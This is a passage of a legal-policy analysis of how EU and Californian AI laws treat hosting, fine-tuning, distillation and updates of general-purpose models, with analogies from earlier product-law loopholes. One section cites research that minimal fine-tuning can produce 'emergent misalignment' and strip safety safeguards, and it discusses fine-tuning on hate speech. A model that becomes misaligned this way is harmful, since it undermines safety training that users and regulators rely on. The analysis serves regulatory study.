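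| Free download, with optional paid support or premium tools | Yes |
| Free download after an identity check | Yes, if the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| Free download, with a ban on certain dangerous uses | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria |
| Free for research, paid for commercial use | No |
| Free until a product passes a certain number of users | No |
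| Available only on the developer's own site, for a fee or with paid advertising | No |

A developer can therefore sell access through its own API and keep the exemption, as long as the weights are also freely available. If it removes the download but keeps the paid API, it loses the exemption, even though the model has not changed.

Llama does not meet these conditions. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Few companies are that large, but the guidelines list user thresholds as disqualifying and make no exception for high ones. The licence also withholds rights to the multimodal models from Europeans, which would probably be enough to disqualify those models. A developer can therefore hardly exclude the Union and claim the exemption under the same licence. An integrator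 that became the provider of such a model could not rely on the exemption either.

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. The copyright and training-summary duties still apply because an open release may reveal little about the training data. But it may reveal equally little about how the developer trained and tested the model, which the technical documentation would cover. The exemption also removes the duty to appoint a representative, so when a foreign developer publishes an open model, the Commission may have nobody in the Union to ask for the two remaining documents.

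Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. A company that builds a chatbot on an exempt model must still meet the Act's rules for the chatbot.

### Duties for whoever trained the model

California and New York avoid most of these problems by placing responsibility on the company that trained the model or began training it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers in New York.

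The brand on a white-label product and the choice of cloud platform therefore do not affect which company is responsible. That company always has some connection to the training, so it probably has the information it needs to perform its duties. If one company orders a model and another trains it, both might be responsible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the test as whether a company "trained or initiated the training", and the company that ordered the model arguably initiated its training. This could duplicate paperwork, but it would not leave the model without a responsible company.

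The disadvantage is that the law doesn't cover a host even when it can't be enforced against the developer. If a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a frontier model and a company in San Francisco sells access to it, only the laboratory owes the transparency report. California would have to enforce its law against a company that may have no office or assets in the United States.

Splitting a group into a laboratory and a sales company does not bring the laboratory under California's revenue threshold, because the test includes affiliates' revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the split may affect whether anyone owes the transparency report. The laboratory could argue, as described earlier, that its sister company is not a "third party", and add that the sister company, which then sells access to the public, is not a frontier developer. On that reading, nobody owes the report. A court could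 reject the argument by holding that the laboratory makes the model available to the public through its sister company, since the definition does not require a direct contract with the user.

### The platforms' case

The strongest point in the platforms' favour is that they did not train the models. A cloud company cannot summarise training data it has never seen, and testing the model would not reveal where the data came from. Treating every platform as a provider would also multiply the paperwork. Meta names twelve companies that host or distribute Llama and says there are many others. If each had to document the model, regulators would receive at least twelve sets of documentation for it, all less reliable than Meta's own.

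Platforms could add that strict duties would make them more selective. A repository that had to check the training history of every upload might accept models only from large companies with legal departments, which would hurt the small and academic developers that the open-source exemption is meant to help. Platforms can also point to Article 2(5), which preserves the EU Digital Services Act's liability rules for intermediaries. Under those rules, a hosting company is generally not liable for illegal material its customers store until the company knows about it.

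Some platforms already allocate responsibility by contract. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences for models on its data and AI platform, including Llama and Claude, and states that customers are responsible for complying with them. Such terms protect the platform against its customers, but they cannot change who owes a statutory duty.

These arguments apply better to a repository than to a cloud marketplace. A repository stores files that other people upload. A cloud company may choose which models to list, run them on its own machines, bill the customers and keep the logs, which makes it harder to describe as a passive host. It can also suspend a model for every customer at once, which the developer of open weights cannot do.

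The arguments do not rule out lighter duties either. Importers and distributors of high-risk AI systems must already check that the provider has completed certain steps, but they do not have to know how it built the system. EU rules for goods also extend some duties to warehouses that ship for foreign sellers. A cloud company could check that a training summary exists before listing a model, and pass reports of serious incidents to the developer.

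## Fine-tuned, distilled and updated models

Unlike cloud companies that only host a model, many companies alter the models they receive. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own correspondence so that the model answers customers in the bank's style. Developers also keep changing their own models after release. In either case, anyone applying a release-based law must decide whether the result is still the same model and, if it is a new one, who is responsible for it.

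Recital 97 of the EU AI Act states that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify how much change makes a model new. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this with one rule for the original provider and another for everyone else.

### Changes by the original provider

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the main training that builds its general abilities. If the provider later changes the model, or has someone else change it on its behalf, the Commission still counts it as the same model. For example, a French laboratory that releases a model in March, retrains it on medical texts in June and sells the result under another name in September still has one model.

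The laboratory therefore cannot avoid its duties by renaming the model. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. But a model enters the market only once, so launching the September version does not restart any duty that falls due before market entry, even if it is far more capable than the March version.

The provider must also keep counting compute after release. If it releases a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds 2×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 passes the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider should notice this and notify the Commission. Article 51(2) refers to all the computation used for the model's training and does not exclude computation after deployment, so an objection based on recital 111, which describes cumulative compute as work to improve the model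 "prior to deployment", would be weak.

Customers can fine-tune some models through the developer's API without holding the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office's published questions and answers also link responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customised version is part of the developer's model. If the customer downloads the weights and runs identical training on its own machines, the customer is the modifier and a different test applies.

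### The one-third test

An outside company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third threshold is high. The guidelines approximate training compute for many language models as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. By this formula, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens used about 3×10^25 FLOP. To exceed one third of that, a modifier would have to train the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

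A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

#### When the modifier does not know the original figure

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed line:

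- For an original model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

Two companies could make identical changes to the model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, each using 8×10^24 FLOP. A company that knows the original figure would compare its compute with 10^25 and fall below the threshold, while one that cannot find out the figure would compare its compute with 3.3×10^24 and become a provider.

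The difference is larger for models without systemic risk. If the original model was trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, the actual threshold is 3×10^24 FLOP and the fallback threshold is ninety times lower. A modifier who doesn't know the original training compute would then become a provider by using 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of that compute.

The original developer controls much of this information. According to the European Commission's summary of the documentation duties, authorities can obtain details of the computational resources a provider used, but the list of what the provider must give companies building on its model does not mention those details. A customer can therefore become a provider because the original developer did not disclose them. A customer who has downloaded the weights can count the parameters and look for the size of the training set, while an API customer may have no basis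 for an estimate.

Not knowing the original model's training compute occasionally helps the modifier instead. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. If it designated one trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, a third of that would be 2×10^24 FLOP, which is below the fallback threshold.

Even a modifier with good information may not be able to tell whether it has crossed the one-third line, because the guidelines allow estimates a 30% margin of error. A reported 3×10^25 could mean a true figure between 2.1×10^25 and 3.9×10^25, which puts the one-third line between 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25. The modification of 8×10^24 falls within that range.

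### Several modifications in a row

Suppose someone modifies the same model three times, each time using 30% of the original training compute. Each round uses 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the one-third threshold, but together they use 90% of the original compute. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and do not explain how to treat a series of modifications.

If one company carries out all three rounds, there are at least three ways to count:

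| Method | First round | Second round | Third round | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round separately, against the original model | 30% | 30% | 30% | No |
| Each round separately, against the model as it then stands | 30% | 23% | 19% | No |
| All rounds together, against the original model | 30% | 60% | 90% | Yes, in the second round |

Adding the rounds of modification together fits the guidelines best, because the test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission already treats successive rounds by an original provider as the development of one model, and it would be odd to let a modifier restart the count by pausing between rounds. But a company could count each round separately and point out that nothing in the text forbids it.

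Adding the modifications together is much harder to justify when three unrelated companies make them. The third company may not know what the first two did, and it has used only 30% itself. On the ordinary reading, none of them becomes a provider. A clause that aggregates related modifications would cover the single company more easily than these three.

An earlier draft, the Commission's consultation text of April 2025, dealt with part of the problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, it had a second test for models with systemic risk. A modifier would also become a provider if adding its compute to the original model's brought the total above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They approved of this test because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among several firms.

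The section on modifiers in the July 2025 guidelines omits the second test. Suppose a company adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, so the Act presumes that the modified model has systemic risk, but the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, which is below the one-third threshold. The Commission could reply that the threshold is only indicative and that this modification significantly changed the systemic risk. That would be harder to argue because the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing one third.

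Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model complies when its modification falls below the threshold. The law firm takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. That provider may never learn of the changes, so perhaps nobody will update the documentation, even though fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

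### Cumulative compute in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Under subdivision (i), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

If a company trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and later trains it further with 4×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the model a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

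Suppose that two affiliates, companies under common control, split the training of a model. The first trains it with 7×10^25 operations and hands it to the second, which adds 4×10^25. The model arguably still passes the threshold, because the Act counts "the original training run" without requiring the same company to have carried it out. But subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who trained the model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither affiliate has used that much. The model could therefore be a frontier model with no frontier developer, in which case no company would owe any of the Act's duties for it.

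The affiliates could add that the Act pools their revenue to determine whether a developer is "large", so the legislature knew how to treat a corporate group as a single unit and did so only for revenue.

One reply is that subdivision (h) refers back to the technical specifications in (i), which include the original run, so a court might attribute all 1.1×10^26 operations to the second affiliate. Another is that if a parent company planned and paid for both stages, it may be the person that "initiated the training" and used the computing power. Both readings suit the Act's purpose better, but the first fits poorly with the words "the person has used", and the second depends on how the group organised the work.

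The table compares the two laws, assuming that each modified model reaches the EU market.

| Training | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One company uses 7×10^25, then 4×10^25 | One model with one provider | The company is a frontier developer |
| One affiliate uses 7×10^25, another adds 4×10^25 | The second affiliate is the provider, since it added 57%; if it acted on the first's behalf, the first remains the provider | Possibly no frontier developer |
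| An unrelated company adds 4×10^25 to a model trained with 2×10^26 | No new provider, since the company added only 20% | The original company is a frontier developer; the modifier probably isn't |

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given every version of a covered model a legal status, which SB 53 does not do. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill put copies with less fine-tuning in a separate category, "covered model derivative", along with unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

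### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, so developers have good commercial reasons to make one. It can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, which is a problem for laws that use compute to determine which models they cover.

Under the guidelines, a provider counts the compute it used to generate private training data from a teacher, including any outputs it discarded, but does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, and a company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate examples from it and 3×10^24 to train a student. The student's total is 4×10^24, well below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 5.4×10^25.

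Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that techniques which reuse an existing model, including distillation, can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. At that upper limit, the distilled model could match one trained from scratch with 4×10^25 FLOP. The estimate is rough because the experiments behind it were not designed to measure such savings. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the saving when they apply a compute threshold.

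The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a powerful distilled model below it can still be covered in two ways. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Both routes require someone to test the model first. Hacker and Holweg would reverse the burden of proof by treating a model distilled from one above the threshold as equally capable unless the evidence shows otherwise. That would be harsh on a tiny model that kept little of its teacher's ability. It would also be hard to apply to developers who train on public text, because other models wrote some of that text and the developers may not be able to tell which.

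A company that distils someone else's model should count as the provider of a new model, because it has trained a separate set of weights. For example, a company might use 4×10^24 FLOP to distil a model, which is forty times the 10^23 FLOP that normally indicates a general-purpose model. It would then owe the ordinary duties for the whole new model, including a summary of all its training content. If the new model were treated as a "modification" of the original, and the original had taken 5×10^25 FLOP to train, the company would owe nothing because it had used only 8% of the original compute.

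The result may be different when a laboratory distils its own model, keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and says it understands "model" broadly for this reason. If the teacher and student are one model, selling the student in the Union places that model on the market, and the laboratory owes systemic-risk duties that extend to the teacher. If they are separate, the teacher is subject only to the uncertain rules on internal use. The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether they are one model, since the passage on counting compute allows for a teacher that "coincides" with the student and for one that does not.

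In California, the same arrangement probably avoids the requirement to publish a transparency report. Suppose training took 3×10^26 operations for the teacher and 5×10^25 for the student. The laboratory never deploys the teacher, and the student is too small on its own to be a frontier model. The teacher's operations probably don't count toward the student's total, because training new weights on a teacher's outputs is not naturally read as a modification "applied to" the teacher. The laboratory is still a frontier developer and owes the duties that do not depend on deployment, but it would not have to publish a report on either model.

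### Small changes with large effects

A compute test is often a poor measure of changes in safety, because a small amount of training can make a large difference. Hacker and Holweg (December 2025) cite empirical research in which even minimal fine-tuning caused "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour. They report that the danger is greater when the new data contain bias or contradict the model's safety training.

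The compute involved is far below any threshold in force. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 3×10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used in its original training. The one-third threshold is more than 300,000 times higher. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives removing safeguards as an example of a risky change that needs little fine-tuning, and adds that a company can stop training just below any compute threshold.

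Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from an online forum. If the organisation does not become a provider, it has no duty to assess the result. The original provider did not make the change, and the rules for high-risk systems do not normally apply to a chatbot. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful if minimal fine-tuning can change behaviour unexpectedly.

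A simple test still has advantages. A small company that could not afford a safety evaluation can usually show that it used far less than a third of the original compute. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and a rule that treated every fine-tuned version as a new model would burden thousands of businesses that adapt models for routine work.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a short, structured check for serious new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or failed the check. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the check, while fine-tuning on data known to contain hate speech would not. The weakness is that the modifier carries out the check and benefits from passing it. A rule could instead depend on the type of change, such as whether the modifier altered the model's safety features, though some safety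 features will change by accident.

Another option is to compare the model's behaviour before and after modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) mentions a 2025 framework that would treat a modified model as new based on changes in its behaviour, measured directly or through proxies. Behavioural change is closer to the real concern than compute is, but the result depends on which behaviours assessors test, and a modifier cannot know the result before modifying the model.

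### Versions the developer judges for itself

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report.

As with "extensive" internal use, the developer therefore writes the test itself. It has some incentive to write a fair one, because the framework is public and binding. If the developer later changes the test materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A court could decide that the statutory phrase has a meaning independent of the framework, and that a framework that almost never requires a report is wrong. Smaller frontier developers need not publish a framework, so outsiders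 cannot see what test they use.

Whether an update counts as substantial depends partly on which earlier version it is compared with. A company that updates its model every month and compares each version only with the one before may never find a substantial change, even if the December version behaves quite differently from the January version it last reported. Comparing each version with the last one reported would detect the cumulative change.

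A test based only on further training would also miss some updates. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can offset a hundredfold cut in training compute by letting the model answer with a hundred to a thousand times more compute than is optimal. A developer could therefore make a released model more capable by letting it work longer on each request, without changing its weights. SB 53's threshold does not count the compute used to answer requests, but the phrase "substantially modified version" is broad enough to cover such an update if the developer's framework also covers it.

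Under the same wording, a model already in use when SB 53 took effect needs no transparency report until its developer deploys a substantially modified version.

### Rules for models already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act contains express transition rules, which are more lenient for earlier releases. The release date and the meaning of "the same model" can therefore both affect a provider's costs.

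| Already on the EU market | By this date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | The provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| A high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | The Act applies only after a significant change in design; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| A system that generates synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | The provider had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as AI-generated |

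The July 2026 amendment made the rule for high-risk systems more generous. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" lawfully reached the market or entered service. Later units of the same design get the same treatment. A company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years under the old rules, as long as the design doesn't change.

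This departs from the item-by-item approach of EU product law. The amendment gives companies a reason to make an early first sale and then avoid improving the product. That could harm safety if a company postpones a useful redesign because it would make the whole Act apply. A defender would answer that software has no meaningful individual units, and that customers need to be able to buy more copies of a system they already use.

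The grace period for general-purpose models, by contrast, has a fixed end, but changes to a model do not cut it short, because the Commission applies it to models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The July amendment did not change this rule. The guidelines also excuse providers of these older models from retraining them, or making them unlearn data, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but providers must disclose and justify such cases.

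Suppose a laboratory released a model in June 2025 after training it with 2×10^25 FLOP. During 2026 it trains the model with another 2×10^25 FLOP, and in October it sells the much stronger result under a new version number. On the Commission's reading, this is still the June 2025 model, so the laboratory has until August 2027 to comply. If an unrelated company had downloaded the June 2025 weights, done the same training and launched the result in the Union on the same day, it would be the provider of a new model because it had used as much compute as the original training. Its duties would begin at once.

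## Earlier product laws avoided by changing delivery

Companies were avoiding product laws by changing how they delivered their products long before anyone had to decide whether an API supplies a model. Television services, software firms, gun-kit sellers, laboratories and pharmacies each found a law that covered one form of delivery but not another that gave the customer much the same thing. Courts closed some of these gaps and legislators closed others. In one case, a court decided that the law had never covered the activity.

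### A separate antenna for every viewer

Under the US Copyright Act of 1976, a company needs the copyright owner's permission to perform a work publicly, which includes transmitting it "to the public". Aereo, which began operating in New York in 2012, streamed broadcast television to paying subscribers without permission. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned an antenna to that subscriber alone, saved a separate copy of the programme and streamed that copy only to them.

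Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers performed the works. It also argued that, even if it did perform them, thousands of private transmissions did not amount to a public performance. The federal appeals court in New York accepted the argument about private transmissions.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 25 June 2014, according to Willamette Law Online's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* (2014). Justice Breyer's majority opinion, available in the database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, relied on the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which ran cables from antennas on hills to people's homes, merely helped viewers to receive a signal. Congress rewrote the Act in 1976 largely to overturn those rulings. The majority reasoned that Aereo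 performed under the Act because it did much the same thing as those companies with newer equipment. It also held that a company can transmit one performance through many separate transmissions, just as a person can send one message to several friends in separate emails.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The customer chooses what to copy, so the shop does not do the copying. He shared the majority's feeling that Aereo's service ought not to be allowed, and thought it might be unlawful on other grounds. But he wrote that any loophole in the Act was for Congress to close. He also pointed out that if the test was resemblance to live cable television, Aereo could try to avoid it by making subscribers wait until each broadcast had ended.

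Aereo suspended its service within days. It then argued that if it was enough like a cable company to need permission, it should be able to use the licence that cable companies get by paying fixed fees. The Copyright Office and the trial court disagreed, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

An AI developer could imitate Aereo by running a separate copy of its model for each customer and claiming that it never supplied "the public". The ruling suggests that a US court might treat the customers together as the public. However, the majority relied heavily on the 1976 amendments, and no AI statute has a comparable history. The majority also expressly left questions about cloud computing for later cases.

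Drafters can use the opinion's distinction between a car dealership and a valet. A dealership provides cars to the public, but a valet does not, because the drivers already own the cars the valet returns to them. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that runs a model for the business that commissioned it would not be supplying that model to the public.

### Software that stays on the server

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a copyright licence, not a regulation. It lets anyone run, change and share a program on certain conditions. The main condition of version 2, published in 1991, applies on distribution. Anyone who gives someone a copy of the program must also offer the source code, including any changes.

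Web companies could modify a GPL program, run it on their own servers and let millions of people use it through a browser. Because they did not distribute copies, they could keep their changes private.

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, responded in 2007 with two licences. GPL version 3 deliberately preserves the gap, because its definition of "convey" excludes interaction over a network when nobody receives a copy. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes the gap in section 13, which requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the source code to all users who interact with it remotely through a network. Authors can therefore choose whether hosted use triggers the duty. Many prefer the GPL because businesses are more willing to use software they can modify privately.

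The AGPL's clause also had a gap. It applies only to modified programs, so a cloud company that hosts an unmodified one has no obligations under section 13. In October 2018 the database company MongoDB replaced the AGPL with a stricter licence, which requires anyone who offers its program as a service to also publish the surrounding software, such as the tools for backup and monitoring. Three months later Amazon launched a competing database that accepts MongoDB's commands but does not use the newly licensed code. Stricter terms also put users off. Google, for example, has a published policy against using AGPL code.

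The AGPL case is probably the closest match to API access, since in both cases people use software without receiving a copy. But the AGPL's terms are conditions a copyright owner attaches to permission, so a company that dislikes them can choose another program. To avoid a statute, it would have to leave the market. The duty to offer source code can also sensibly begin when the first user connects, because offering a file takes minutes, whereas a risk assessment has to start much earlier.

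### Medical devices used from a distance

EU rules on medical devices traditionally applied once a manufacturer placed a device on the market or somebody put it into service in the Union, so a company could avoid them by keeping the device abroad and selling Europeans only the result. For example, a customer in Lyon might post a saliva sample to a laboratory in California, which would analyse it with a device never sold in Europe and email back a report.

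The EU closed this gap with Article 6 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021. Under paragraph 2, a device that is "not placed on the market" must still comply with the Regulation if a business uses it to provide a diagnostic or therapeutic service to somebody established in the Union and offers that service online or by other means of communication, directly or through intermediaries. A parallel regulation, which began to apply a year later, sets the same rule for laboratory tests, such as the one on the saliva sample.

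Article 6 applies the product requirements to a device used in a service without treating the device as having entered the market, which avoids stretching the definition of supply. National authorities can ask the service provider for the manufacturer's declaration that the device complies. On public health grounds, a member state can also order an online provider to stop. These powers are hard to use against a small laboratory with no European office. A provider that bought its equipment also depends on the manufacturer having drawn up the declaration.

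The AI Act's rule on outputs used in the Union, discussed earlier, addresses a similar problem more broadly. The medical rule in Article 6 applies only when a business offers a service to someone in the Union, so it would not cover a provider that serves only Americans, even if a customer later forwarded a report to someone in Spain. It is also easier to apply, because a diagnostic device has a stated purpose and the report goes to an identifiable patient. The output of a general-purpose model may pass through several companies, none of which offers the model itself to anyone in Europe.

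### Guns sold as kits

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms sellers to hold federal licences, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and make sure each gun has a serial number, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Act defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and the frame or receiver of such a weapon, which is the part that holds the firing mechanism.

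Some companies sold gun kits with a frame that was not quite finished. The buyer drilled a few holes, removed some plastic and assembled the gun. The sellers maintained that the kit was not a firearm, so they skipped the background checks and serial numbers. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures the Supreme Court later cited.

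The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule in 2022 that treated many of the kits as firearms. Manufacturers and others challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 26 March 2025 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that Justice Gorsuch wrote for a majority of seven. He focused on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which, according to The Washington Times (2025), a buyer could turn into a working pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools. He reasoned that in ordinary speech the name of a manufactured object can include an unfinished one, such as a table that arrives in a flat box. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented.

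The ruling was limited because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole. According to a commentary from the Independent Institute, the Court held only that the rule's definitions can validly apply to some products. Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that a seller can still argue that a particular product falls outside the Act. A kit that requires special tools or expertise might fall outside it. Sellers therefore have some reason to leave more of the work to the buyer, although that makes the kit less attractive.

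AI developers can also deliver an unfinished product, for instance by releasing a base model and leaving customers to train it to follow instructions. A US court might again look at what the buyer can easily make from it. But the ATF was able to rely on the words "may readily be converted", and the trigger clauses of the AI Act and SB 53 contain no similar wording.

Those laws need such words less because their definitions do not require a finished product. In the EU, a base model that can already do many tasks counts as a general-purpose model, whether or not it works well as a chatbot. A drafter who wanted to borrow the phrase would also have to name the abilities that a customer can readily add, because a model, unlike a pistol, has no final state with a commonly known function.

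### Tests that a laboratory makes for itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical tests before companies can sell them. Since Congress gave it general powers over medical devices in 1976, the agency has maintained that those powers cover "laboratory-developed tests", which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For decades it mostly chose not to enforce its device rules for these tests. Many of the early tests were simple, and hospital laboratories made them for their own patients.

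Companies later built national businesses on the exemption. A company that sold test kits to laboratories might need FDA review for the kit, but it could usually avoid that review by keeping the test in one laboratory and having doctors across the country send in samples. Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after reports of unreliable results, offered most of its tests this way.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its leniency toward laboratory-developed tests over four years. It estimated that the rule would affect about 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories. A federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, before any of its requirements took effect. He held that a device is a physical product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. He also noted that Congress had passed a separate law on laboratory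 quality in 1988, which he took as evidence that Congress had not given this task to the FDA. The agency did not appeal, and restored the old wording of its regulation in September 2025.

Laboratories had argued, with some justification, that the exemption was useful. A hospital can develop a test for a rare disease when no manufacturer would find it profitable to do so, and can change the test quickly when the science changes. In the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, the FDA required laboratories to obtain emergency authorisation before using their own tests. It relaxed that policy on 29 February 2020, after laboratories complained that the requirement was delaying testing. But the FDA had also collected examples of inaccurate tests that led to patients receiving the wrong treatment.

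The EU's device rules cover own use and then exempt some of it. Article 5(4) of the Medical Devices Regulation treats a device that a health institution makes and uses as having been put into service. Article 5(5) then lifts most of the requirements if the institution meets several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a suitable quality management system and keeps documentation on the device.
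- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the basic safety requirements.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The parallel regulation on laboratory tests has similar conditions, but the EU has postponed the condition about equivalent products until 31 December 2030. Hospitals had objected that it would force them to replace tests that worked well.

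A developer's internal use of its own model raises much the same question as a laboratory's use of its own test. But every laboratory test concerns a patient, and a doctor outside the laboratory sees the result, whereas an internal model may affect no identifiable outsider until something goes wrong. American laboratories are also inspected under the 1988 law, so they remained under some supervision after the Texas ruling. AI developers face no equivalent inspections. The EU condition about equivalent products would make little sense for a developer whose internal model is more capable than anything on sale.

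### Drugs prepared for one patient

A US drug manufacturer must obtain FDA approval before selling a new drug. Pharmacists have always prepared some drugs for individual patients, such as a patient who is allergic to a dye or a child who can't swallow tablets. Congress protected this practice, called compounding, in 1997 through Section 503A of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section exempts a compounded drug from approval and from factory manufacturing standards if a pharmacist makes it for an identified patient with a prescription. The pharmacist may prepare limited quantities in advance.

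Some pharmacies grew to operate as manufacturers while still being called pharmacies. The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts made drugs in bulk and shipped them around the country. In 2012 it sent more than 17,000 vials from three contaminated lots of a steroid to clinics in 23 states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people with fungal infections and 64 deaths.

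The company had not stayed within the exemption, so its conduct was largely a breach. Federal prosecutors said it used false prescriptions, some in the names of celebrities and fictional characters, and a jury convicted its president of racketeering and fraud in 2017. But uncertainty about the law had made enforcement harder. The Supreme Court had struck down section 503A's limits on advertising in 2002, and appeals courts then disagreed over whether the rest of the section survived. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, six years before the outbreak.

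In November 2013, Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act, which removed the unconstitutional limits on advertising and created a new category, the "outsourcing facility", in section 503B. These facilities can supply hospitals in bulk without a prescription for each patient, but they must register with the FDA, follow the manufacturing standards, accept inspections and report serious side effects. Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that does not register must fill only individual prescriptions or get approval as a manufacturer.

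Later disputes concerned the remaining conditions. Compounders may not regularly make what is essentially a copy of a drug on sale, but this limit is relaxed during a shortage. When the weight-loss drug semaglutide was in shortage, compounders made it in large quantities. After the FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025, some sellers kept offering versions with altered doses or added vitamins, which they described as personalised.

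An AI developer could likewise describe a model as a custom version for each customer. Counting vials helps distinguish a pharmacy from a factory, but counting versions would reveal little about an AI developer, because a thousand customised versions may share one underlying model. Compounding also has an independent check, since a doctor who does not work for the pharmacy must decide that the patient needs the drug, whereas an AI customer usually decides for itself whether it needs the model.

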